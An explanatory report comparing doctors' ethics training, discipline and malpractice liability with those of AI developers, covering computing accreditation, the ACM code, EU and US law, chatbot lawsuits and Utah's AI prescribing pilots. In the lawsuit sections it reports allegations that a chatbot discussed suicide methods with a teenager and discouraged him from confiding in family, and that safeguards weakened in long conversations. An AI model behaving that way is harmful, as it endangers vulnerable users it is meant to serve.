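Defensive medicine is probably real, but smaller and less consistent than doctors' own accounts suggest. The Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes limits on patients' right to sue, calls it a myth and blames excess testing on workload and revenue. Revenue may well explain part of the excess, since doctors who earn a fee for each test have a reason to order more. But a cap on damages does not change those fees, so revenue alone cannot easily explain why treatment fell after some states introduced caps.

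### Telling patients about errors

Some hospitals use communication and resolution programmes to try to learn from mistakes without waiting for a lawsuit. The hospital tells the patient what went wrong, investigates, and offers compensation if poor care caused the injury. It can then use what it learned to prevent the same mistake. Sage and Underhill think hospitals are well placed to run these programmes, partly because many medical errors have organisational causes that no single doctor can fix. Like Mello and colleagues, they favour making hospitals, rather than individual doctors, mainly responsible for malpractice on their premises.

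There is little rigorous research on these programmes. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* reviews 18 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, five of which cover communication and resolution programmes. Fourteen of the 18 compared figures before and after a change, with no control group. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a drop in claims came from the programme or from a fall in claims across the whole state.

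Counting claims is also a poor way to measure safety. A hospital that apologises and pays promptly may face fewer lawsuits while injuring just as many patients. Patients would still benefit from getting an explanation and compensation without going to court. But researchers would need to count injuries as well to show that openness makes care safer.

### Judging the whole package

American doctors face training, licensing and the threat of lawsuits all at once, and researchers have no similar group of doctors who face none of them for comparison. They have to study small differences instead, such as one extra course or a lower limit on damages. A small change may have no visible effect even if scrapping the whole system would be disastrous. Most doctors behave well, but that does not show that the system is the reason, because many would probably behave well without it.

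Training, discipline and liability may also depend on one another. A board can more fairly punish a doctor for ignoring consent if every doctor has learned what consent requires. But learning the rule helps little if nobody enforces it. The nurse who reported Fata recognised that he was harming patients and told the right authority, so more ethics training for her would not have saved anyone, but a proper investigation might have.

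American patients probably get more honest information about risk than they did in 1960. But court rulings, ethics teaching and patients' expectations all changed over the same decades, so the historical record doesn't show how much each contributed either.

A group of hospitals could test training more directly by introducing a course on consent in some departments before others, in random order, and asking patients what they had understood before they agreed to treatment. The studies do not yet show that compulsory ethics training prevents harm to patients, so for now the best argument for it is that doctors need to know the rules they will be judged by.

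## What ethics training do AI developers get, and does it work?

Neither American nor EU law requires AI developers to study ethics before building a system that gives health advice. Some developers study ethics in a computing degree, some belong to a professional society that has a code, and those making medical devices must follow quality rules that require competent staff. But each arrangement covers only part of the workforce, and none lets a public board stop someone from working on AI. There is also little evidence that the training works. Two randomised experiments tested whether people in computing choose differently after seeing a professional code, and neither found an effect.

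### Computing degrees

ABET, a private body, accredits degree programmes in computing and engineering. Its ethics requirement is about as vague as the one for medical schools. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* requires graduates to be able to "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles". It also requires programmes to cover security, privacy, and the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society, but it does not prescribe courses or hours for ethics.

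Programmes must assess how far their students achieve this, but they may assess only a sample, and the purpose is to improve the programme. A computing student who writes a good essay on privacy and then mishandles real users' data has not obviously failed any requirement in ABET's criteria. Medical schools must go further and require each student to behave ethically towards patients.

Degrees in data science have a more specific requirement that includes "legitimate use and algorithmic fairness". Draft criteria for AI degrees, from October 2025, would require at least 42 credit hours of AI coursework and list "Ethics and responsible AI" as one of seven fundamental topics, alongside others such as machine learning and system architecture. CSAB (2026), the society that leads ABET's work on computing criteria, announced that the accrediting commission had approved the AI criteria in July. A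 final vote was due on 6 November, and the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027. They would apply only to programmes with artificial intelligence, machine learning or something similar in the title, so they would not cover a computer science student who specialises in AI.

Another set of proposed changes would apply to every accredited computing programme. According to a separate notice from CSAB (2026), they would add the responsible use of AI to the required topics and define "professional responsibilities", a phrase the ethics requirement already uses without explaining. ABET will not decide until autumn 2027.

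The bigger difference from medicine is that ABET accreditation is optional for computing departments. Some leading departments do not seek it for their computer science degrees, and their graduates have no trouble finding work because no licence depends on it. ABET's criteria also don't cover doctorates, which many AI researchers have. Other developers taught themselves or trained in physics or mathematics.

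Universities can also follow curriculum guidelines from the main professional societies. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the current version, CS2023, in early 2024. One of its 17 subject areas is "Society, Ethics, and the Profession", which gets about 18 of the roughly 270 hours of material recommended for every computer science student. The guidelines are only advice, so a department can adopt the technical material without the ethics.

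### The ACM code

The ACM adopted its first code of ethics in 1972 and last revised it in 2018. Under the code, computing professionals should avoid harm, be honest and respect privacy. They should also evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly and take extraordinary care with machine learning.

Anyone who joins the ACM agrees to follow the code, and the society can punish members who break it. Under the procedure in place in 2022, enforcement began with a written complaint, normally filed within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee decided whether to pursue it. If an inquiry found a violation and the member contested the penalty, the case could go to a hearing before the society's council, where any sanction needed the votes of three-quarters of all council members. The member could instead get a hearing before a panel of three, two of whom had to agree.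 The procedure has since changed, and an appeals committee now hears appeals, which the president used to decide.

The possible penalties include:

- a letter of admonishment
- counselling or community service
- a ban from ACM conferences or volunteer work
- a ban on publishing in some or all ACM journals and proceedings
- suspension or expulsion

A publication ban could seriously damage an academic's career. It would matter much less to an engineer at an AI company, who can also keep working after being expelled from the ACM. The ACM's disciplinary process does not cover engineers who never joined.

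The ACM may also decline a complaint if another organisation has a stronger interest in it, or if it is already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. These are sensible limits for a voluntary society, but they could exclude many of the most serious cases. The society keeps proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, though it may tell members the result. According to Communications of the ACM, some people think the society's central place in computing obliges it to disclose more. Other developers also can't learn from rulings that are kept confidential.

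### The EU's AI literacy duty

European law comes closest to a general training requirement, but it requires much less than medical ethics training does. Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers and deployers (roughly, the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them) to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy".

The duty was nearly removed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that it would have replaced the duty with measures to encourage training. The European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for amendments that kept a duty on companies, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. After negotiations with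 the member states, Parliament adopted a compromise on 16 June 2026. The compromise, which also postponed the Act's rules for many high-risk systems, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. They should consider what these people already know and whom the system will affect, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed this as a pragmatic adjustment, though it also means a company could comply while some of its staff learn very little.

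The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A course on why a diagnostic model fails more often on dark skin would fit this definition, but one on what to do when a manager wants to release the model anyway would go beyond it.

It is also unclear how much the duty applies to the people who build AI. Its wording mainly covers operation and use, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The duty may therefore not cover a developer who works only on unreleased models.

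The Act lets employers choose how to train staff. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written before the amendment, warns that just asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough. According to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*, national regulators were to begin enforcing the duty on 3 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strict they will be. The duty falls on the organisation, so an employee who skips the training has not broken the Act.

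### Medical software and general chatbots

Companies that make medical devices, including software that counts as a device, face stricter rules. ISO 13485 is the international standard for managing quality in this industry. A company that follows it must identify the skills needed for any job that affects product quality, make sure the people doing that job have them, check whether training worked, and keep records. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the standard part of its binding rules. Manufacturers in Europe commonly use it to show they comply with EU device law.

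A companion standard, ISO 14971, covers risk. Suppose a company makes an app that checks photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer. Its staff have to identify what could go wrong, such as the app calling a melanoma harmless, and estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be. They compare the result with limits the company set in advance. If the risk is too high, they should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings. They must check that each measure works and keep watching for problems after the app goes on sale. The people who do this need to understand the device, its use and the methods of risk management.

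Neither standard requires a course in ethics, but complying with them involves ethical judgement. Someone has to decide, for example, how many missed cancers are acceptable in exchange for fewer needless biopsies. The standards require a company to make this decision deliberately and write down its reasons, which an inspector can later read. The anaesthetists did something similar in the 1980s when they reduced a broad duty of care to specific checks.

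These rules mostly don't apply to general chatbots, even though people ask them about symptoms and medicines every day. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. The AI Act also uses intended purpose, which it defines as the use the provider intends, judged by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A program sold to diagnose pneumonia is a medical device, but an assistant sold for writing, coding and general questions usually isn't, even if some of those questions are about health.

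A disclaimer alone does not decide whether the rule applies, because regulators can also look at how a company promotes its product. Oddly, the rule may require a full quality system from a small company whose only product checks moles, but not from the maker of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, even though the chatbot will give an opinion on the same photograph. American law separately exempts some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

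The World Health Organization (WHO) and the US National Academy of Medicine have both written guidance that applies whether or not a product is a medical device. In 2021 the WHO set out six principles for AI in health, including protecting people's autonomy, promoting safety and making someone accountable for harm. In its 2024 guidance on large models that handle text, images and other data, the WHO asks developers to involve patients and health workers from the early stages of design. It also asks them to build models for well-defined tasks that the models can perform accurately and reliably, which is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

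The National Academy of Medicine published a code of conduct for health AI in 2025. Its six commitments cover many of the same topics, such as fairness and involving the people affected, and include monitoring how systems perform after release. Its audience includes hospitals, researchers and patients as well as developers. Both documents are voluntary, so a developer who ignores them faces no penalty from either organisation.

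### Ethics inside technical work

Some universities teach ethics within technical courses, much as many medical schools do. The best known programme is Harvard's Embedded EthiCS, which the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started in 2017. Philosophers work with computing lecturers to design a session, usually with an assignment, for an existing course. In the week they learn to train a hiring model, machine learning students might also discuss when such a model counts as discriminatory. Students meet ethics in several courses and see that their computing lecturers take it seriously, which addresses part of the hidden curriculum, at least at university.

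The evaluations resemble the weaker studies of medical ethics courses. The University of Toronto has a similar programme, and a team there reported in 2022 that a module increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it. These are reasonable aims for one class, but the team relied on students' own reports and did not follow them into jobs.

Researchers in Munich and elsewhere have proposed a version of "embedded ethics" for development teams, in which an ethicist joins a medical AI project at the planning stage and works with the engineers throughout. The advantage over a university course is that the team can still change the product. An ethicist who asks early where the training data came from may prevent a problem that would be expensive to fix a year later. But an ethicist employed by the company may be reluctant to oppose a launch, and one from outside may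 not hear about important decisions. Published accounts mostly describe how these collaborations work, not whether the resulting systems harm fewer patients.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

The best-known experiment on this question is *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers gave 11 dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

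For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma was based on an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo before joining a competitor. Another resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate", in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test.

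| Group | Would write software to evade a test | Would copy company data to a personal drive |
|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| Students not shown it | 7 of 34 | 1 of 34 |
| Professionals shown the code | 21 of 49 | 5 of 49 |
| Professionals not shown it | 21 of 56 | 6 of 56 |

The most worrying result, though it has little to do with the ACM's code, is that 40 per cent of the professionals said they would write the cheating software. Yet 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. Only 39 knew that the ACM had a code.

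The experiment provides only limited evidence against codes. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. In a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, for example, 71 per cent of those shown the code chose the first option, against 59 per cent of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the study tested whether the ACM's text adds anything to a general statement like that. It also measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

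The study had one hopeful result. Nineteen students mentioned afterwards that they recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the story were significantly more willing to write the software. Perhaps a memorable scandal teaches more than a list of principles. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to learn about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway. Only one professional mentioned the story, so the result could not be checked among professionals.

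A larger trial has since tested a multimedia version of the ACM code. Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Codes of ethics in IT*, randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see it or not, and then asked them about ethical dilemmas and their own morals. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The researchers describe their method as passive and suggest testing more active forms of teaching. That seems right, since a medical student is unlikely to learn how to obtain consent from a video about the principle of autonomy.

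*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies to support the idea that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. Research outside software is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues list several experiments and surveys, mostly from business, in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no effect. They also cite a 1996 study of computer misuse at work, in which codes mattered less than whether employees tended to deny responsibility for their actions. A code may help when a company visibly follows it, a condition that a short questionnaire about an imaginary employer can't reproduce.

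*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) examines codes of ethics for software engineers and argues for teaching engineers to deliberate about ethical questions as they arise. It also points out that some decisions, including whether to build a product at all, belong to the business as a whole. Better deliberation could help a developer choose what data to collect, but it won't help much when senior managers have already made the decision.

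### What developers do when they are worried

It is hard to find out how developers handle real ethical problems. McNamara and colleagues first tried pilot interviews, but found that participants might not remember ethical decisions they had faced or might be uncomfortable discussing them face to face. The researchers turned instead to an online forum for software engineers and kept 82 relevant posts, on matters such as users' data, poor-quality code, honesty towards customers, and when to report a problem. These are closer to the everyday lapses that medical schools treat as matters of professionalism than to the dramatic dilemmas in many AI ethics courses.

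In 2023, David Widder, then at Carnegie Mellon University, and three colleagues published a study of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents. Participants described concerns that ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many had noticed the problem on their own but lacked the power to fix it. Some could not risk losing their jobs, and company incentives often discouraged acting on concerns. People with strong concerns were probably more likely to take part, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. But it suggests that training developers to spot ethical problems will achieve little in a company where nobody has to listen to them.

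Even people whose job is ethics have this problem. In another study from 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues at Stanford and Google interviewed technology workers responsible for putting AI ethics into practice. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and their work was hard to express in the metrics that managers used. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on, and they often took a personal risk when they raised a concern.

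Volkswagen's engineers were in a similar position. Some of them objected to the cheating software and told their managers, but they did not go to the authorities, and the company kept selling the cars. One estimate attributes 59 early deaths in the United States to the extra pollution. A doctor who gets no answer from a hospital can complain to a state board, which can investigate, though it sometimes fails to. Software engineers have no equivalent board, so if their managers don't act, they must find a regulator with authority over the product, go to the press, or resign.

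## Who is liable when an AI system harms someone's health?

Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends twice the right dose of a blood thinner because it doesn't account for the patient's weak kidneys. The doctor accepts the recommendation, and the patient has a brain bleed. In the United States, the patient would probably sue the doctor and the hospital first. The patient might also sue the AI company, but would have little reason to sue the engineer who built the dosing model.

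American courts have almost always refused to hold software developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. Patients can still sue an AI company for ordinary negligence or over a defective product, and families of people who died after using chatbots have done so. The European Union is about to make product liability claims easier.

### The doctor and the hospital

The patient must prove the usual elements of malpractice to win against the doctor. Blaming the computer's recommended dose is a weak defence, because doctors routinely check kidney function when they prescribe many blood thinners.

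Liability would be harder to assign in other cases. Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, points out that an advanced system is valuable partly because it detects things doctors can't. Its best advice will therefore sometimes look wrong to them, and it isn't always clear whether to blame a doctor for following such advice or for overriding it.

The hospital is generally liable for the negligence of the doctors and nurses it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it never tested the AI tool on its own patients or kept using it after pharmacists reported strange doses. Its contract with the AI company may determine which of them pays, but a patient who never signed that contract can still sue both.

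### Why courts rejected software malpractice

Malpractice law applies to people the courts regard as professionals. According to Tobey, judges look for signs such as uniform training, industry standards and state licensing, and most have found too few in software.

The main exception is *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989). A company hired consultants from an accounting firm to supply a computer system that its staff could run with minimal training. A federal appeals court held the consultants to a professional standard because of their "superior knowledge and expertise" in computer systems. An Indiana court reached a similar result in 1986, reasoning that someone who orders custom software is more like a patient seeking treatment than a customer buying soap.

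Few courts followed. In *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), Monsanto claimed malpractice, alleging that a developer had failed to deliver working software on time. The federal judge rejected the claim, partly because Missouri generally limits malpractice claims to occupations that the state licenses. As a guide to policy, this reasoning is somewhat circular, since it exempts developers from professional liability on the grounds that no one has made software development a profession.

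These were business disputes, so they don't settle how a court would rule on a patient's brain injury. Tobey expects courts to reconsider as software takes over work for which the law already demands professional care. If no doctor makes the decision, the programmer may be the person closest to the harm. Courts also have a simpler route, because an influential summary of American law applies special standards to skilled trades as well as professions, and its examples include pilots, electricians and plumbers.

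But a malpractice claim might not help the patient much. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that such a claim replaces the test of reasonable care with the more forgiving standard of customary care. If most developers didn't test dosing tools on people with kidney disease, the company could cite that custom in its defense. The court in *Diversified Graphics* noted that a breach of a professional standard is harder to prove. Choi would rather have courts start with strict liability, which applies even when the developer wasn't careless.

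### What patients argue instead

An ordinary negligence claim depends on whether the AI company took reasonable care. The patient might show that the company had no test cases involving patients with poor kidney function, or that it ignored earlier reports of overdoses.

A product liability claim concerns the tool instead. The patient could argue that the design was defective because a simple check on kidney function would have caught the error, or that the company failed to warn doctors about the weakness. But product law developed around physical goods, and courts have often treated information differently. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be, and compared it to an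 aviation chart. A dosing tool seems more like the chart, while a chatbot that discusses medicines has similarities to both the chart and the book.

Few court decisions deal with injuries from medical AI, so much of this remains untested. The patient would face several obstacles.

**Causation.** The patient has to show that the correct dose would probably have prevented the bleed, which is difficult because blood thinners can cause bleeding even at the right dose. The company could also argue that the doctor would have chosen the same dose without the tool. Even if that fails, it can argue that a trained professional, not its product, prescribed the dose. Courts have long treated this as a reason to shift responsibility away from manufacturers, especially those that properly warned the doctor. The argument is weaker if the doctor had no practical way to check the recommendation, and it doesn't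 apply if the patient got the dose directly from a chatbot.

**Contract terms.** People who use a chatbot at home usually accept terms that limit the company's liability or send disputes to private arbitration. Tobey notes that courts enforce such terms even though users rarely read them. A Texas mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had tried to force her into arbitration under terms that her son accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. A separate legal rule bars many negligence claims for purely financial loss, which has defeated claims by business customers but wouldn't stop a patient with a physical injury.

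**Section 230** is a 1996 federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides, so a patient usually can't sue a social network over a stranger's bad medical advice. Sharma lists it among the barriers to holding technology companies to account. It gives AI companies weaker protection, because a chatbot composes its own answers. The two legislators who wrote the law have said that it doesn't cover generative AI, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

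### Suits over chatbots and users' deaths

The best-known suits concern conversations with chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, which play fictional characters. Garcia also sued the company's two founders personally, as well as Google, which had a licensing deal with the company.

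Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and she was not prepared at that stage to call its output speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others. They did not publish the terms, and because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

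In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California that November, four of them over suicides.

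The Raines sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and reserved the option to add up to ten employees as defendants. So plaintiffs' lawyers have at least considered suing individuals, but mostly senior ones. An employee can in principle be liable for their own negligence, but the employer is usually held liable for it and has far more money. It is also hard to prove which of several hundred people made the decision that caused the harm.

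### Did the suits make the companies change?

Both companies introduced new protections soon after families sued them, but they were under other pressure as well.

| Date | Pressure on the company | What it announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | New protections for users under 18 |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | A separate model for under-18s, with parental controls to follow |
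| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI; the Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, about chatbots and children | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| September–October 2025 | More families sue Character.AI; senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors | Character.AI decides to end open-ended chats for under-18s |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced OpenAI's safety changes. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. It also admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, a problem at the centre of their complaint. But a company can't build such features in a few days, so at least some of the work had probably begun before the suit.

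Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors is even harder to trace to one cause. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Many of those reports covered the lawsuits, so the suits may have had much of their effect indirectly. The suits probably sped up the changes, but nobody can show that the companies would not have made them anyway.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

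Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Under Chapter 11, a company can keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself, and most lawsuits against it stop. People with claims against the company have to compete with its other creditors for whatever money is left.

Character.AI's financial problems, as well as the lawsuits, contributed to its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that cites high costs together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, describes significant trouble with revenue. Ending open-ended chats for under-18s probably made this worse, and the company did so partly in response to legal pressure.

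Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company was also looking for a buyer for the business. Several families with serious claims could exhaust $20 million even before other creditors took their share.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address safety and privacy. Their concerns included chatbots that pose as doctors. A new owner may want to buy the technology without the old liabilities, so regulators have to press for safer design during the sale.

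### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. It covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that Recital 13 treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. A manufacturer can be a person or a company, so a self-employed developer who sells a dosing app could be personally liable, but an employee who writes the same code for a company would not be the app's manufacturer.

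The patient with the brain bleed would still have to prove that the tool was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains. To help with this, the directive lets a court order the company to disclose what it knows and present it in an understandable form. If the patient faces "excessive difficulties" because the technology is so complex, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, and the company can then try to disprove them. According to Inside Privacy, patients can also claim for psychological harm, which matters for chatbot cases.

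While the company controls the software, it may remain liable for faulty updates or for failing to supply security updates. Januschewsky (2026) adds in *Neue Produkthaftung* that an organisation doesn't become a manufacturer merely by using AI internally. So the hospital in the dosing case would still face a claim under ordinary medical negligence law.

EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and many are late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), product liability lawyers at Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by September, while twelve others had drafts. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Januschewsky reports that the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, patients generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although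 judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

The rules will also differ slightly between countries. Most countries let a manufacturer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Finland doesn't allow this defence, which could be important for AI systems that fail in ways even their makers didn't expect. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect. That may make claims easier, but Lanphear and colleagues question whether EU law permits it.

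A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over negligent use or development of AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants a new law to cover testing and development, which the product directive does not cover because it applies only once a product is on the market or in service.

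### American bills

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many suits over AI used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers publish certain technical information about their models. The doctor would remain responsible for the advice. In the dosing case, the AI LEAD Act would strengthen the claim against the AI company, while the RISE Act could leave the patient with only the doctor and hospital to sue.

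Since January 2026, California law has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation in other ways. A second California law requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

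In most hospitals, a doctor approves the dose before the patient gets it. Utah is testing systems in which the doctor's role shrinks over time. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company during a limited trial. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, runs the first such trial in prescribing.

A patient proves their identity, photographs an old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about their health. The AI can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids, and it must refer complicated cases to a doctor.

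In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the doctor reviews it soon afterwards, and in the third, only a random sample is checked, which Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts at about 10 per cent. Each group of drugs can leave the first phase only after 250 prescriptions have been filled and the state has given permission.

Doctronic's AI could only renew prescriptions, so it could not double the dose of a blood thinner, but a renewal can still cause an overdose. If a patient's kidneys have got worse since a doctor chose the dose, the old dose may now be too high. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised this kind of problem in April, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The board learned of the pilot only after it began, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend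 it immediately.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* is fairly clear about who would answer for the overdose in a lawsuit. Patients keep all their usual legal remedies, and every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor who works for the company. The company can't use its terms to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and it must either have insurance that explicitly covers AI or be able to pay claims itself.

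Professional discipline is less clear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that licensing standards for the doctors involved are "untouched", but its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, partly suspends their enforcement. The state licensing division promises not to act against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. A patient could therefore sue a doctor whom the state has agreed not to discipline, though it is uncertain whether a court would find that the doctor owed a duty to a patient they had never met.

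The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system and requires it to cover claims against the two state agencies, but it does not make any individual engineer responsible. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supports suspending the pilot, objects that doctors remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. Utah's terms partly address this objection, because the company can still be sued. But if the pilot goes badly, the company can lose only its exemption, because it has no medical licence.

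A newer pilot goes further by letting Nolla Health's AI diagnose mild acne and prescribe from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that clinical pilots of this kind normally begin with a doctor reviewing the AI's work in advance, and move to lighter monitoring only after the AI's decisions have matched the reviewers' often enough. Mild acne is a sensible place to start because a wrong cream rarely does lasting damage. For the same reason, the pilot can't show how the arrangement would work after a fatal mistake.

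### How insurers are responding

Insurers are starting to separate AI from the other risks they cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI risks. Armilla, for example, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

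Older exclusions can apply to software companies too. Tobey describes a 2012 case in which Smartcop, facing claims from a sheriff's office, argued that an exclusion for professional computer services didn't apply because it sold products. The court held that the exclusion applied either way. An AI company whose general policy excludes both software and AI could have no insurance for the dosing claim.

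Utah's insurance rule is useful for this reason, but it also lets a company promise to pay claims from its own funds. That promise is worth little if the company goes bankrupt.

For now, insurers have less influence over AI design than they had over anaesthesia in the 1980s, when their records of past claims guided safety work. An insurer that covers dosing tools could eventually use its claims in the same way, for instance by charging a developer less if it tests its model on patients with kidney disease. But an insurer that excludes AI altogether pays no AI claims, so it has little reason to collect the data.

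### Does this resemble the pressure on doctors?

No board licenses AI developers, just as few boards effectively licensed doctors in the 1840s, so a lawsuit is one of the few ways an injured person can demand an explanation. AI companies have responded partly by trying to limit their liability, much as Frank Hastings Hamilton's fracture tables helped doctors lower what juries expected of them.

The main difference is who gets sued. A nineteenth-century surgeon who set a leg badly had to defend that work in court, often in front of neighbours and competitors. The engineer who left kidney function out of the dosing model will probably never be named in the case. The company's executives have a reason to change the tool and can order engineers to do it, but the law gives an engineer little personal reason to object if the company decides a fix is too expensive.

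The doctor who accepts the dose, by contrast, has a strong personal reason to check what the AI recommends, but can't retrain it and may not know what it was tested on. The person an American patient can most easily sue is therefore often the one with the least control over the AI's design. The EU's new directive should shift more of this legal pressure to the AI company, but not to its employees.

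## Where does the comparison between doctors and AI developers hold?

Doctors and AI developers both make decisions that can injure people who can't check their work. In 1889 the Supreme Court let West Virginia license doctors for much the same reason, and that reason applies at least as well to someone who takes dosing advice from a chatbot. But medical ethics also relies on things that most AI developers don't have, such as a patient they owe loyalty to and a board that can stop them from working.

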